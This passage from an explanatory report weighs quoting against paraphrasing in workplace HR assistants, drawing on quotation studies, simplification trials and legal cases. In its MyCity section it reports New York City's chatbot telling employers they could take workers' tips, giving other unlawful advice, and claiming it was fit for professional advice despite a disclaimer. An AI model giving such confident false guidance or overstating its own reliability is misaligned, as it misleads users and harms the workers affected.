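| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.964 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.985 | 0.639 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.990 |

The constrained method scored at least 0.981 on every set, while SEMQA fell to 0.371 on one set of medical questions. A passage described a test for air traffic controllers as open to "anyone", but SEMQA quoted this as "anyone in the general public", an error that would matter in an eligibility rule. NEST's copied fragments were usually genuine but often useless. In one answer, it copied a single digit and gave the number of aircraft as 11 instead of 117.

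The few remaining failures seem to have happened when the model produced the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token. The software didn't recognise the bracket, so it never applied the constraint. A text search of the finished answer would catch these cases.

An exact quotation may still be the wrong one. On questions about aviation and space, with one passage supplied, at least 98% of the constrained quotations were genuine. Only 19–40% matched the reference quotation exactly, though the quoted text contained a correct answer in 80–89% of cases. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still selects which text to quote. It can also close the bracket at any point and write whatever it likes outside, as in this invented answer:

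> All staff can take [up to 16 weeks' parental leave].

This would get a perfect score for its quotation, although "All staff" is wrong.

The constraint also takes time. With passages of about 830 tokens on average, answers took 6.0–6.6 seconds, compared with 1.6–2.5 seconds for SEMQA. Most employees could probably wait that long for an answer about leave. A bigger obstacle is that the software has to change token probabilities while the model generates text, which is straightforward with an open model but usually not with a commercial one.

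A less strict method adjusts the probabilities of possible next words without ruling any out. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy exact text from contracts, research papers and code. The models' main errors were substituting a plausible word partway through and copying past the right stopping point. Substitution is more dangerous in a workplace rule, because copying too far usually just adds another sentence of the policy.

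Both errors tended to occur when the scores for the right token and its strongest competitor were close. The researchers' software, CopyGen, learns to correct the model's choice in these cases. Across three small open models, it raised the share of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms (an increase from 40% to 54% would be a gain of that size). Some copies still contained errors.

### Asking a model to quote

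The simplest method is to tell the model to quote exactly, and the best current models usually comply. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a short exact quotation to every claim. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check for exact wording, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only 69.0% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An employer that switches to a cheaper model could get fewer exact quotations from the same prompt.

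*VetScore* found a similar spread. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93% of excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, so the low match rates overstate how often the meaning changed.

The models copied text accurately but often quoted too little of it to support their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of those claims. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. The missing support was usually in the document. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1% for Opus.

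A simple text search can turn a prompted quotation into a guaranteed one. If the quotation isn't in the source, the assistant can show the stored passage instead. The details of the search matter, though. The clinical study's check allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, and GPT-5.4 used ellipses often in the veterinary test. This shortened quotation would pass such a check:

> An employee … may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave

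For workplace rules, the check should reject ellipses. It should also search for the quotation as one continuous passage, because models sometimes join sentences from different places. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 was asked for the last three sentences of a speech and returned text that matched separate parts of it. A model that did this with a policy could put the general rule next to an exception from another section.

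### Training a model to quote from memory

An earlier project tried to make models quote without giving them a document. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) generated several answers to each question and measured how much of each appeared word for word in Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer the answers that quoted more, a method they called Quote-Tuning.

The QUIP-Score is the percentage of all 25-character sequences in an answer that also occur in a chosen collection of text. For Llama 2 7B, training raised the average score from 34.9 to 54.5, while telling the model to use information attributable to Wikipedia raised it only to 36.2. The largest relative gain in the project's experiments was 130%, but even a trained model mixed quoted fragments with its own words.

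The method suits public reference works better than an employer's policies, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Even if a policy were in that data, the model might quote an old version from memory. The score can also hide a small but important error. The first sentence of the leave rule has 165 characters, and so 141 sequences of 25 characters. Changing "16 weeks" to "12 weeks" alters 25 of those sequences, so the wrong sentence would still score 82 when measured against the policy itself.

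## When quoting is better than paraphrasing, and when it is not

The argument for quoting workplace rules has four premises:

1. Copied words can't alter the rule.
2. The assistant selects every passage that matters to the person asking.
3. That person can understand the passages and apply them.
4. The assistant adds nothing misleading around the quotation.

If all four conditions are met and the quotation comes from the current policy, the employee learns what the rule requires. Exact copying guarantees only the first condition. A paraphrase also depends on the other three, and its rewording must preserve the rule's meaning. Quoting therefore removes one source of error and leaves three, and it may make the rule harder to understand.

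### When copied sentences mislead

Quoting a single sentence preserves its figures, verbs and order of steps, which are most of what a technician needs from a safety rule. An answer built from several quotes is less reliable, because words such as "they", "this" and "otherwise" depend on the sentences around them for their meaning.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) measured how often this causes trouble in news summaries. The researchers collected 1,600 summaries of 100 English articles, produced by 16 programs that copy sentences, or parts of sentences, in their original order. Four annotators, including two of the researchers, found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of the summaries. The examples in the table are invented extracts from a leave policy.

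| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference: a word such as "they" now points to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "An employee with 12 months' continuous service may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave. They should ask their agency." (In the policy, "they" were agency workers.) |
| Incomplete reference: the reader can't tell what the word points to | 15.4% | "HR may waive this period." |
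| Incorrect link: two pieces join up in a way the source doesn't support | 1.1% | "Agency workers are not eligible … if the child arrives early." |
| Incomplete link: a linking word has nothing to connect to | 10.7% | "Otherwise, the leave is unpaid." |
| Other misleading selection | 4.9% | "up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay" |

The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems. In one of the study's examples, a program joined "More than 200 climbers have died" with "to clean up the trash", which wrongly implied that people who died trying to reach the summit of Everest had died collecting rubbish there.

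The headline figure probably overstates the danger for workplace rules. With the two most common problems, readers can often see that something is missing. An employee who reads "HR may waive this period", for example, is likely to ask which period. Only incorrect references and incorrect links make an extract state something that the source doesn't, and together they affected at most about 5% of summaries. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier study in which about 30% of reworded summaries from the same news collection did the same. All these programs are now old, and they summarised news rather than answering questions, so the difference between the rates for copying and rewording is more informative than either rate alone.

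The program that copied the first three sentences of each article caused the fewest problems, while the two that picked the pieces that best matched a human summary caused the most. Copying a rule as one block is therefore safer than copying selected parts of it. Employers can also write sentences that make sense alone. In the leave rule, "Agency workers are not eligible" would be safer as "Agency workers are not eligible for parental leave".

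Existing software may not catch these problems. Two checkers designed for reworded summaries, FactCC and DAE, correlated at only 0.11 and 0.05 with the number of problem types the annotators found. A measure the researchers built for copied text reached 0.54.

### Selecting every passage that matters

The second premise is the hardest to satisfy. The best span-marking model in *ACL-Verbatim* missed more than half of the relevant words, and much larger models also quote too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested models on clinical guidelines, checking whether each claim in an answer had a citation, whether the quotation was exact, and whether it supported every detail of the claim. GPT-5 mini did best, but only 78.3% of its claims passed all three checks. Kimi K3 attached an exact quotation to 97.9% of its claims, but only 33.1% had full support.

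Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since GPT-5 mini beat both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Most failures were partial. For Opus, 97.7% of claims had an exact quotation that supported at least part of the claim. Longer claims explained only part of the shortfall.

An answer can be fully supported and still be incomplete. For example, an answer that cites only the first sentence of the leave rule could pass all three checks but leave out the exclusion of agency workers. The judge in the clinical study received only the question, the claim and its quotations, so it couldn't detect a missing exception.

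### Understanding the original wording

Quoting a rule exactly doesn't help an employee who can't understand it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, is the largest test of whether models can make difficult text easier to understand. The researchers had 4,563 people read short texts on one of six subjects, randomly assigning them to see the original, a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each. People with a background in a subject were excluded from its group.

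Among people who could look at the text while answering, those with the original got 44.3% of questions right and those with the simplified version got 48.2%. The gain varied by subject:

| Subject | Texts | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 5 | 14.6 |
| Finance, including tax and employment | 7 | 5.5 |
| Law, including housing and contracts | 5 | 3.5 |

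The law texts are probably the most like a workplace policy. Guidroz and colleagues describe the gain for law as significant, but their estimate of it is probably imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for biomedical texts, which came from a group of similar size, extended about six points either side of the estimate. With a similar margin, the interval for law would run from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 9.5.

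Participants got more than half of the answers wrong with either version. They were paid survey-takers with no personal interest in the texts, and someone planning their own parental leave would presumably read more carefully. But the questions tested what a passage stated, and an employee also has to work out how it applies to them. There appears to be no similar trial with staff reading their own employer's rules.

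Simplification also raised people's confidence by 0.24 on a five-point scale and made the task feel easier by 0.33. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. An employer that asks staff which version they prefer may therefore learn little about which one they understand.

The simplifier in this trial was developed more carefully than a typical workplace assistant. Google refined its prompt over 824 rounds, using other models to score readability and errors. But the scoring deducted only 1 point for making a claim less specific, compared with 4 for adding something untrue. Changing "28 days' written notice" to "advance notice" would probably lead to only a 1-point deduction, although an employee could lose their leave because of it.

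A rough calculation shows how much additional drift would cancel the benefit. Assume that nobody can answer correctly from a text that the model has spoiled. The two averages would then be equal if further errors spoiled about 8% of the simplified texts:

> 1 − 44.3/48.2 ≈ 0.08

For comparison, the pharmacists who checked GPT-4's rewritten hospital guides found changes of meaning in 12% of subsections. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of those changes wouldn't affect the answer to a particular question. Still, an ordinary assistant that rewords a rule carelessly could easily lose a benefit this small.

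### False conclusions from true rules

The fourth premise is about the assistant's explanation of the rule. An assistant can state a rule accurately and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, as New York City's MyCity chatbot did. MyCity answered business owners' questions about public law and wasn't an HR assistant, but some of its worst answers were about employees' rights.

New York City launched its chatbot in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. During a news investigation in March 2024, reporters asked it whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the answer. The answer began with "Yes", followed by an explanation that employees who receive at least $20 a month in tips must report them to their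 employer, which must report them in turn. It continued, "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion" of the tips.

New York's Labor Law forbids employers from demanding, accepting or keeping any part of a worker's tip. The page the chatbot linked to was about reporting tips and did not address whether an employer could take them. Quartz also asked the chatbot and got a similar answer.

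This answer would have been just as unsafe, and perhaps worse, if the chatbot had put the reporting rule in quotation marks, because the false conclusion would have seemed to come from an official text. But if the chatbot had shown only the passage, the owner would have seen a paragraph about reporting tips and probably realised that it didn't answer the question. Wasting the owner's time with an irrelevant quotation is less harmful than giving a false conclusion that could cost waiters part of their pay.

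Checking that a rule entails its restatement is not enough to show that the restatement preserves the whole rule, but it is a good test for a gloss, meaning an explanation added to a quotation. "Employers must report tips" does not imply "employers may keep tips", so a competent checker should reject the second statement. "So you qualify", added after a quotation of the leave rule, would also fail unless the assistant knew the employee's length of service, type of contract and date of notice.

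Other MyCity answers had no such chain of reasoning. According to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, the chatbot also said that no rules required employers to tell staff about schedule changes and that restaurants could refuse cash. Both answers were wrong. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords didn't have to.

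Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The site added a warning not to use the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it still answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general.

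An audit at the end of that year found that many of the problems remained. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says that auditors asked the chatbot about business waste disposal twice in the same words. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

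The city office that ran the chatbot claimed it was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had calculated this from the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Based on questions asked, they put accuracy at between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave it a thumbs down, but users had asked more than 2,200 questions in those months, so the raters may not have been typical.

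In January 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said it would close the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Mamdani, who was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The closure was partly a budget decision, so it doesn't show what error rate a city or an employer should accept.

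### How readers rate quotations and paraphrases

Researchers or journalists judged the answers in the studies above, but Worledge and colleagues paid 31 annotators to compare quotations and paraphrases directly. The annotators rated answers from seven systems to 480 queries. The queries were ordinary web searches, requests for an explanation a third-grader could follow, questions that combine facts from several sources, and medical questions. Five systems used GPT-4 or its source passages to produce the five kinds of answer, from extractive to abstractive. The other two were Google Gemini and GPT-4 with citations added afterwards.

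Perceived utility, which covered relevance, concision and style, rose by as much as 200% from the most extractive answers to the most abstractive. But the most extractive answers were lists of raw search passages, each about 1,000 characters long. Trimming these to the relevant quotations already made the answers significantly more useful, so the 200% does not measure the advantage of paraphrasing over quoting.

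The share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell by as much as half across the same range. This figure also needs careful interpretation. The table gives the share of sentences without full support and the share whose citations supported only part of the sentence. Partial support is harder for a reader to notice than a missing citation.

| Kind of answer | Sentences without full support | Sentences with partial support | Average words per answer |
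|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 10% | 3% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 11% | 7% | 60 |
| Entailed | 15% | 10% | 33 |
| Abstractive, based on the quotations | 24% | 12% | 38 |
| GPT-4, with citations added afterwards | 57% | 12% | 34 |

The steep fall came mainly from adding citations after writing the answer. Rewording alone barely changed the total, although it more than doubled the share of sentences with partial support. An employer that wants paraphrased answers can therefore avoid much of the loss by having the model choose its quotations first and then write the answer from them.

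Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long to check GPT-4's sentences with later citations. For a short rule, an extra 40% is only a few seconds, and it makes no difference to an employee who never checks.

Quoted answers fell short of the top utility rating for different reasons, depending on the type of question. Among those that fell short, 80% of the medical answers were too long, 72% of the explanations for third-graders had an unsuitable style, and 53% of the answers to questions that combined several facts gave the facts without the conclusion. For example, the quoted answer to a question about whether two film directors came from the same country gave each director's nationality but not the conclusion, "no".

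Where the quoted answer fell short, annotators gave the entailed version the top utility rating for 90% of queries, compared with 65% for the paraphrase. Entailed answers can leave information out, so they are shorter and easier to read. But an entailed answer about a leave rule could omit that agency workers are excluded, and the annotators were not rating correctness. High utility is therefore a weak reason to choose an entailed answer for a workplace rule.

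These systems date from 2024. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Australia's national science agency, tested what helps people spot errors in an AI's answers. Participants were given answers about three science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. To check them, each person had either the full article, three passages that software had found in it, or a model's explanation of why the answer was right.

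People shown the passages judged the answers faster than people shown the full article, and about as accurately. People shown explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the wrong answers. This supports showing employees the rule itself instead of the model's reasons for its answer. However, the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

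Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may be better than selected passages for complex questions. They cite earlier work in which people who relied on passages were faster but missed more key information. The errors planted in the study were mostly false details, such as Canada in place of Scotland, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a missing exception.

### Choosing the kind of answer

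When errors matter and the source is already readable, Worledge and colleagues recommend quoting it, as when a lawyer searches case documents. If the wording is too difficult in that case too, as in legal documents for the public, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, which experts should still check. Workplace rules can be of either kind. The leave rule is readable enough to quote, but a pension plan's definition of earnings may not be.

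Some questions need something other than text, so the table adds two options, a rule-based calculator and a person. The calculator is ordinary software that applies fixed conditions to facts such as dates.

| Kind of answer | Suitable questions | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The exact words or the order of steps matter, and the rule is short and clear | Quote the whole rule, including its exceptions |
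| Paraphrase | An error would cost little, or the employee needs an explanation that the rule doesn't contain | Don't let the explanation add or remove a condition |
| Quotation and paraphrase together | The answer affects someone's rights and the wording needs explaining | Tell the employee that the quoted policy prevails |
| Rule-based calculator | The answer follows from dates, amounts or other recorded facts | Have HR approve the conditions and check the facts |
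| Person | The rule leaves a decision to someone, the documents conflict, or the employee disputes the answer | Pass on the question and the relevant text, so that the employee needn't start again |

A model can paraphrase when it tells an employee where to find a payslip, since a mistake wastes only a few minutes. Worledge and colleagues also suggest quoting the most important information in an answer and putting the rest in the model's words. Guidroz and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for difficult web pages, where readers highlight a passage and see a simplified version in the context of the original. A quotation beside a paraphrase takes longer to read, but the leave rule is only 47 words long, so quoting it adds little reading time.

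The MyCity audit shows the value and the limits of a calculator. By October 2025, people had made 140,760 applications for childcare support through the city's website, and 46% were ineligible. The auditors recommended a basic check of the child's age and the household's income. The city replied that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services, and that there are exceptions for children with special needs and for homeless families. The auditors answered that a warning was still allowed, because it wouldn't stop anyone applying. An HR calculator could likewise tell an employee that they appear to have only 11 months' service and refer them to HR, instead of refusing the leave.

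### Five questions about the example rules

"How much parental leave can I take?" calls for a quotation and a short paraphrase, if the assistant can't see the employee's record. The gloss should point to the conditions without deciding whether the employee meets them:

> You can take up to 16 weeks if you meet the conditions below. The policy states: "An employee with 12 months' continuous service may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay, if written notice is given at least 28 days before. Agency workers are not eligible. HR may waive the notice period if the child arrives early."

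A calculator should answer questions like "My leave starts on 1 September. When must I give notice?" It would subtract 28 days and return 4 August. A language model will usually get this right too, but ordinary software will every time. Before anyone can program the calculator, HR has to decide whether notice counts from the day the employee sends it or the day the employer receives it. The leave rule doesn't specify this, and a fluent paraphrase could easily hide the omission.

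An employee might ask, "My baby arrived six weeks early and I haven't given notice. Have I lost the leave?" The assistant can quote the policy's sentence about early births, but it should send the case to HR, which can waive the notice period, and shouldn't predict the decision.

When an employee asks, "I've switched the machine off at the panel. Can I open the guard?", the assistant should quote the safety rule word for word and add no explanation of its own. Switching off at the panel may not isolate the supply, and the employee has not mentioned locking off or testing. A technician who reads the quoted rule might still assume that switching off is enough, so the safety team could add a sentence to the procedure saying that it is not, and the assistant would quote that sentence too.

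When an employee asks what "tested dead" means, quoting the rule doesn't help, because the rule uses the phrase without defining it. A paraphrase such as "checked with an instrument to confirm that no voltage remains" works well. The answer should add only a referral to a qualified person for the test itself, since someone who has to ask what the phrase means probably shouldn't be doing the test.

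## What employees do with an answer, and who bears the cost of a wrong one

A wrong answer does little harm if the employee checks it against the policy before acting on it. Most assistants provide a link for that purpose, so the harm from drift depends partly on how many employees open the link and what they notice when they do.

### Whether people check

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with real HR documents. The researchers asked 34 staff at their own company, a large multinational, to write replies to questions on subjects such as maternity leave, holiday, health cover and travel. About a quarter of the participants worked in HR.

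For each of eight questions, participants saw the relevant document (555 words on average) and an answer suggested by a language model. Four of the eight suggestions were wrong. The researchers warned everyone that the AI might be inaccurate and told them to check its answers against the documents.

They also tested three features meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Each participant had one of these, for half of the questions:

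- writing their own answer before seeing the model's
- reading the document before seeing the question
- seeing the document's sentences coloured by how similar they were to the model's answer

Participants used text from the wrong suggestions 13% of the time and from the correct ones 92% of the time, so they usually spotted the errors. None of the three features significantly reduced the use of wrong text. One participant complained that the colouring rarely marked the part of the document containing the answer.

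Some participants kept the model's wrong answer and added the right one from the document. In a reply about booking a hotel for a personal trip, one participant copied the model's statement that the employee could use the corporate credit card, then added the document's instruction to use a personal card. Another participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then adopted the model's wrong answer after seeing it.

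The replies also scored lower overall when the suggestion was wrong, at 4.34 compared with 5.77 on a scale based on six yes-or-no questions. That gap is hard to interpret because the same four employee questions had wrong suggestions for every participant and may have been harder. One asked how many days of maternity leave the employee would get, and the right reply was to refer them to their manager. The paper's count of people who relied too little on the AI is unreliable. It puts 19 of the 34 participants in groups that never used a correct suggestion, which can't be true if participants used 92% of the correct suggestions.

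These participants were preparing data to train a model, so they had less reason to read carefully than an employee expecting a baby. But they had the document on the screen and were told to check it, while an employee has to decide to open a link and then find the right sentence. The model, Flan-T5, was also old, and some of its errors directly contradicted the document. If an answer omits a service requirement, the employee sees no contradiction in it. The 13% figure is therefore probably too low for omissions like this.

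Displaying the rule beside the answer would at least remove the need to click.

### Simplified rules before language models

People misled readers by simplifying rules long before software did. *Automated Agencies*, a 2023 study of US federal agencies' online guidance tools by the law professors Blank and Osofsky, uses the word "simplexity" for clear, simple explanations of law that is still complicated. If an HR department leaves the 12-month service requirement out of its FAQ without removing it from the policy, the leave rule looks simpler but hasn't changed.

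The officials interviewed had reasons for keeping answers short. One said that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Another agency had tested this and found that users asked follow-up questions whose answers were already in the text they had just received. Putting every requirement in a chat bubble may therefore inform fewer people than leaving some out.

But the agencies didn't measure what the short answers left out. They tracked how often a tool failed to find an answer and asked users whether they were satisfied. Staff and lawyers approved each answer in advance, so one official concluded that a tool could match an answer to the wrong question but the content itself could never be inaccurate. Although the tools were heavily used, some officials believed that nobody relied on them, because people would have to fill in a form before anything became official.

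In *Exceptional Cases*, a response to Blank and Osofsky's later book on the subject, Cauble (2025) discusses one of their examples in detail. A recent graduate has just started a job at a large company and is considering an MBA, but can afford it only if the cost is tax deductible. The graduate consults the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the IRS, the US tax agency, that works through a fixed series of questions. One question is whether the expense relates to a business or employment "already established" when the course began. The graduate has already started work and selects "yes".

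The tool's answer reads at first as if the MBA is deductible, but further down it says that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses, which reverses the answer for this graduate. GOV.UK Chat's reply about winter fuel payments had the same fault. If the graduate stops reading too soon, they may pay for the MBA expecting a deduction that the tax agency won't allow. If they claim it, the agency can demand the unpaid tax and possibly a penalty.

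Cauble also points out that "already established" looks like ordinary English, but courts have given it a technical meaning, so the graduate's "yes" may be legally wrong. An HR assistant could cause the same problem by asking, "Do you have 12 months' continuous service?" An employee who took two months off between contracts may not know. It would be safer to ask for the start date and any breaks, then use HR's definition to decide whether the service was continuous.

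### Who loses from a simplified rule

According to Blank and Osofsky, simplexity mostly harms people who can't afford professional advice, because they have to follow the summary while wealthier people can pay a lawyer to read the law itself. If the guidance is too generous, the agency may later reject the person's claim, and the guidance gives them little protection. If it is too strict, the person never claims, and nobody tells them what they missed.

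The same thing can happen at work:

| Wrong answer | What the employee does | When the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| A new employee with 11 months' service hears that they can take 16 weeks' leave | Gives notice and makes plans | When HR refuses the request |
| A permanent employee whom an agency recruited hears that agency workers are not eligible | Doesn't apply | Possibly never |
| A technician hears that isolating the supply is enough | Opens the guard without locking off or testing | When someone reconnects the power |

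An employer that counts complaints will therefore find more of the generous errors than the strict ones.

Cauble has also measured how people interpret official simplifications. In *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026), 2,191 US adults each read about a taxpayer in one of four situations, then saw guidance on that situation from an IRS publication, screens of the online tool, or an invented conversation with the IRS helpline. The four situations and three sources of guidance made 12 groups.

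In Cauble's study, 29% to 95% of people, depending on the group, reached a conclusion that was probably or possibly at odds with the law. Between 53% and 75% of them were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who were probably right, so a person's confidence is a very poor guide to whether they have understood the rule. Cauble chose guidance that seemed likely to mislead, so these figures don't show how often official guidance misleads people in general.

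Many participants also expected the guidance to protect them. In the two situations where the guidance could seem too generous, 41% and 48% thought the taxpayer would escape penalties. In the other two, 56% and 52% thought the taxpayer would get extra time to correct a tax return. US tax law offers little protection of either kind to people who rely on informal guidance.

In one of the situations, two official versions of a rule led people to different conclusions. A man leaves his city on his doctor's advice to escape wildfire smoke, and wonders whether he can deduct the trip as a medical expense. Of those who read the publication, 77% concluded that he couldn't, compared with 53% of those who used the online tool. The publication warns that a trip for general health doesn't count even if a doctor advised it, but the tool shows that warning only to people who have answered an earlier question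 in a particular way. The law on his case is unsettled, so neither group was clearly right, but the answer should not have depended on the source.

### What language models add

None of these tools composed its own answers, so drift doesn't depend on language models. Language models do change how much control the employer has over the wording. Blank and Osofsky distinguish guidance with fixed wording for everyone from guidance tailored to what each user enters, and would let people hold an agency to the fixed kind. Cauble replies that the tax assistant's guidance is fixed too, because the agency wrote every question and every possible answer. Cauble adds that generative AI would be different, because the agency couldn't predict what answer a user would get.

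An employer that can't foresee what a model will tell an employee has a reason to refuse to be bound by the answer. But the answer seems to address the employee's own circumstances, and Cauble argues that relying on guidance is more reasonable when it appears tailored to the person.

Employees can tell a language model any fact they think is relevant, which is an advantage over the older tools. The tax assistant accepts only the facts that its questions cover, and Cauble's main criticism of automated guidance is that it handles exceptional cases badly. An employee can tell a language model, "An agency recruited me, but I've been permanent for three years." The model may still misapply the exclusion of agency workers, even with this relevant fact.

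Blank and Osofsky's remedies were written for government agencies, but most of them have an equivalent at work:

| Proposal for agencies | Equivalent for an HR assistant |
|---|---|
| Tell users when the guidance departs from the formal law | Name any conditions that the answer leaves out |
| Let users download a record of the exchange | Send the employee a dated copy of the question, the answer and the passages behind it |
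| Keep a public archive of changes to the guidance | Keep earlier versions of the policies and the prompt |
| Publish the whole decision tree | Publish the facts that decide each rule, since a language model has no decision tree |
| Let users cite the guidance as a defence against penalties | Don't discipline anyone who followed an answer in good faith |
| Offer a human adviser when the tool can't answer | Pass the question to a named HR contact |

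The record matters more with a language model than with a fixed tool, because nobody may be able to reproduce the answer later.

### When a benefit summary is wrong

US courts have had to decide what happens when an employer's own summary misdescribes a benefit. The main case is the Supreme Court's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), which involved about 25,000 members of the insurer's pension plan.

Until 1998, CIGNA's pension plan paid retired staff a yearly income based on salary and length of service. The company then replaced this with individual accounts and put an opening sum into each for the benefits already earned. It told staff that this sum represented the full value of those benefits, but the calculation left out many employees' right to retire at 55 on only slightly reduced benefits. One employee, Janice Amara, had earned a pension of $1,833 a month from age 55, but her opening sum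 would have bought her $900 a month. The trial court found that CIGNA had intentionally misled its staff.

That court ordered CIGNA to change the plan. The new plan had promised each employee the greater of their old benefits or the balance of the new account. The court's version would give them the old benefits plus whatever the company had paid into the account since the change. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial court had relied on a section of ERISA, the federal benefits law, that lets employees claim what they are due under the terms of the plan, and a summary is not part of those terms.

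The judges gave three reasons. ERISA requires the plan's administrator to inform staff of their rights "under the plan", which suggests that the information is separate from the plan. ERISA also gives the plan's sponsor, usually the employer, the power to set the plan's terms, so an administrator shouldn't be able to change them by writing a summary. Finally, if summaries were binding, administrators might write them in legal language for fear of leaving something out.

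The last reason is a defence of plain language, but it doesn't excuse careless summaries. ERISA requires a summary that the average member can understand and that is also accurate and comprehensive enough to explain their rights. Staff who suffer from a bad one can ask for what the law calls equitable relief, and the Court described three forms that might apply:

| Remedy | What a court orders | What staff have to show |
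|---|---|---|
| Reformation | A change to the plan's terms | In a case of fraud, that false or missing information materially affected those terms |
| Estoppel | The company must keep to what it said | That they relied on the statement and lost by it |
| Surcharge | The person running the plan must pay for the loss | That a breach of duty caused them actual harm, whether or not they relied on the summary |

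These claims are against a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to run the plan in its members' interests. The Court had already allowed a claim of this type in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), against an employer that deliberately misled staff about the security of their benefits. In the CIGNA case, it left the trial court to decide which remedy suited the facts.

A chatbot's answer about a pension is even less likely than an official summary to count as a term of the plan. Whether staff could get equitable relief is harder to predict. They would have to show that whoever ran the assistant was acting as a fiduciary, and a model dropping a condition by accident is very different from a company misleading its staff on purpose. The case also has limited relevance to ordinary leave, because ERISA usually doesn't cover leave that an employer pays for from its general funds.

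### When a chatbot misleads a customer

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case brought by an airline passenger in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the same answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36, applied within the time limit and got no refund.

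Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information on it. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link, because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part to trust.

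Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the person a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It was careless in making the statement.
4. The person reasonably relied on it.
5. They lost something as a result.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price paid for the flights and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The ruling came 15 months after the first request for a refund. It made Air Canada compensate one person for misdescribing its policy, but left the policy unchanged. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a language model.

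A German court has since reached a similar result. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for false statements its website's chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

### Whether the same reasoning applies to staff

Both chatbot rulings concern consumers, and the CIGNA case concerns a pension plan. None of them decides whether an employer is liable for an HR assistant's account of a leave policy. *Chatbots, Counsel and Caution*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a lawsuit that began in 2026 and arose from an employee's disability benefits. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the employee unlicensed legal advice and encouraged them to break a settlement. The employee was using a public chatbot, not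 the employer's, and the complaint contains only one side's allegations.

The Canadian approach could still extend to staff, because the five-part test the tribunal used comes from an employment case. In *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), Canada's Supreme Court held an employer liable for misleading a job applicant about the position. Employers in other countries would face different tests, and one small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts even in Canada.

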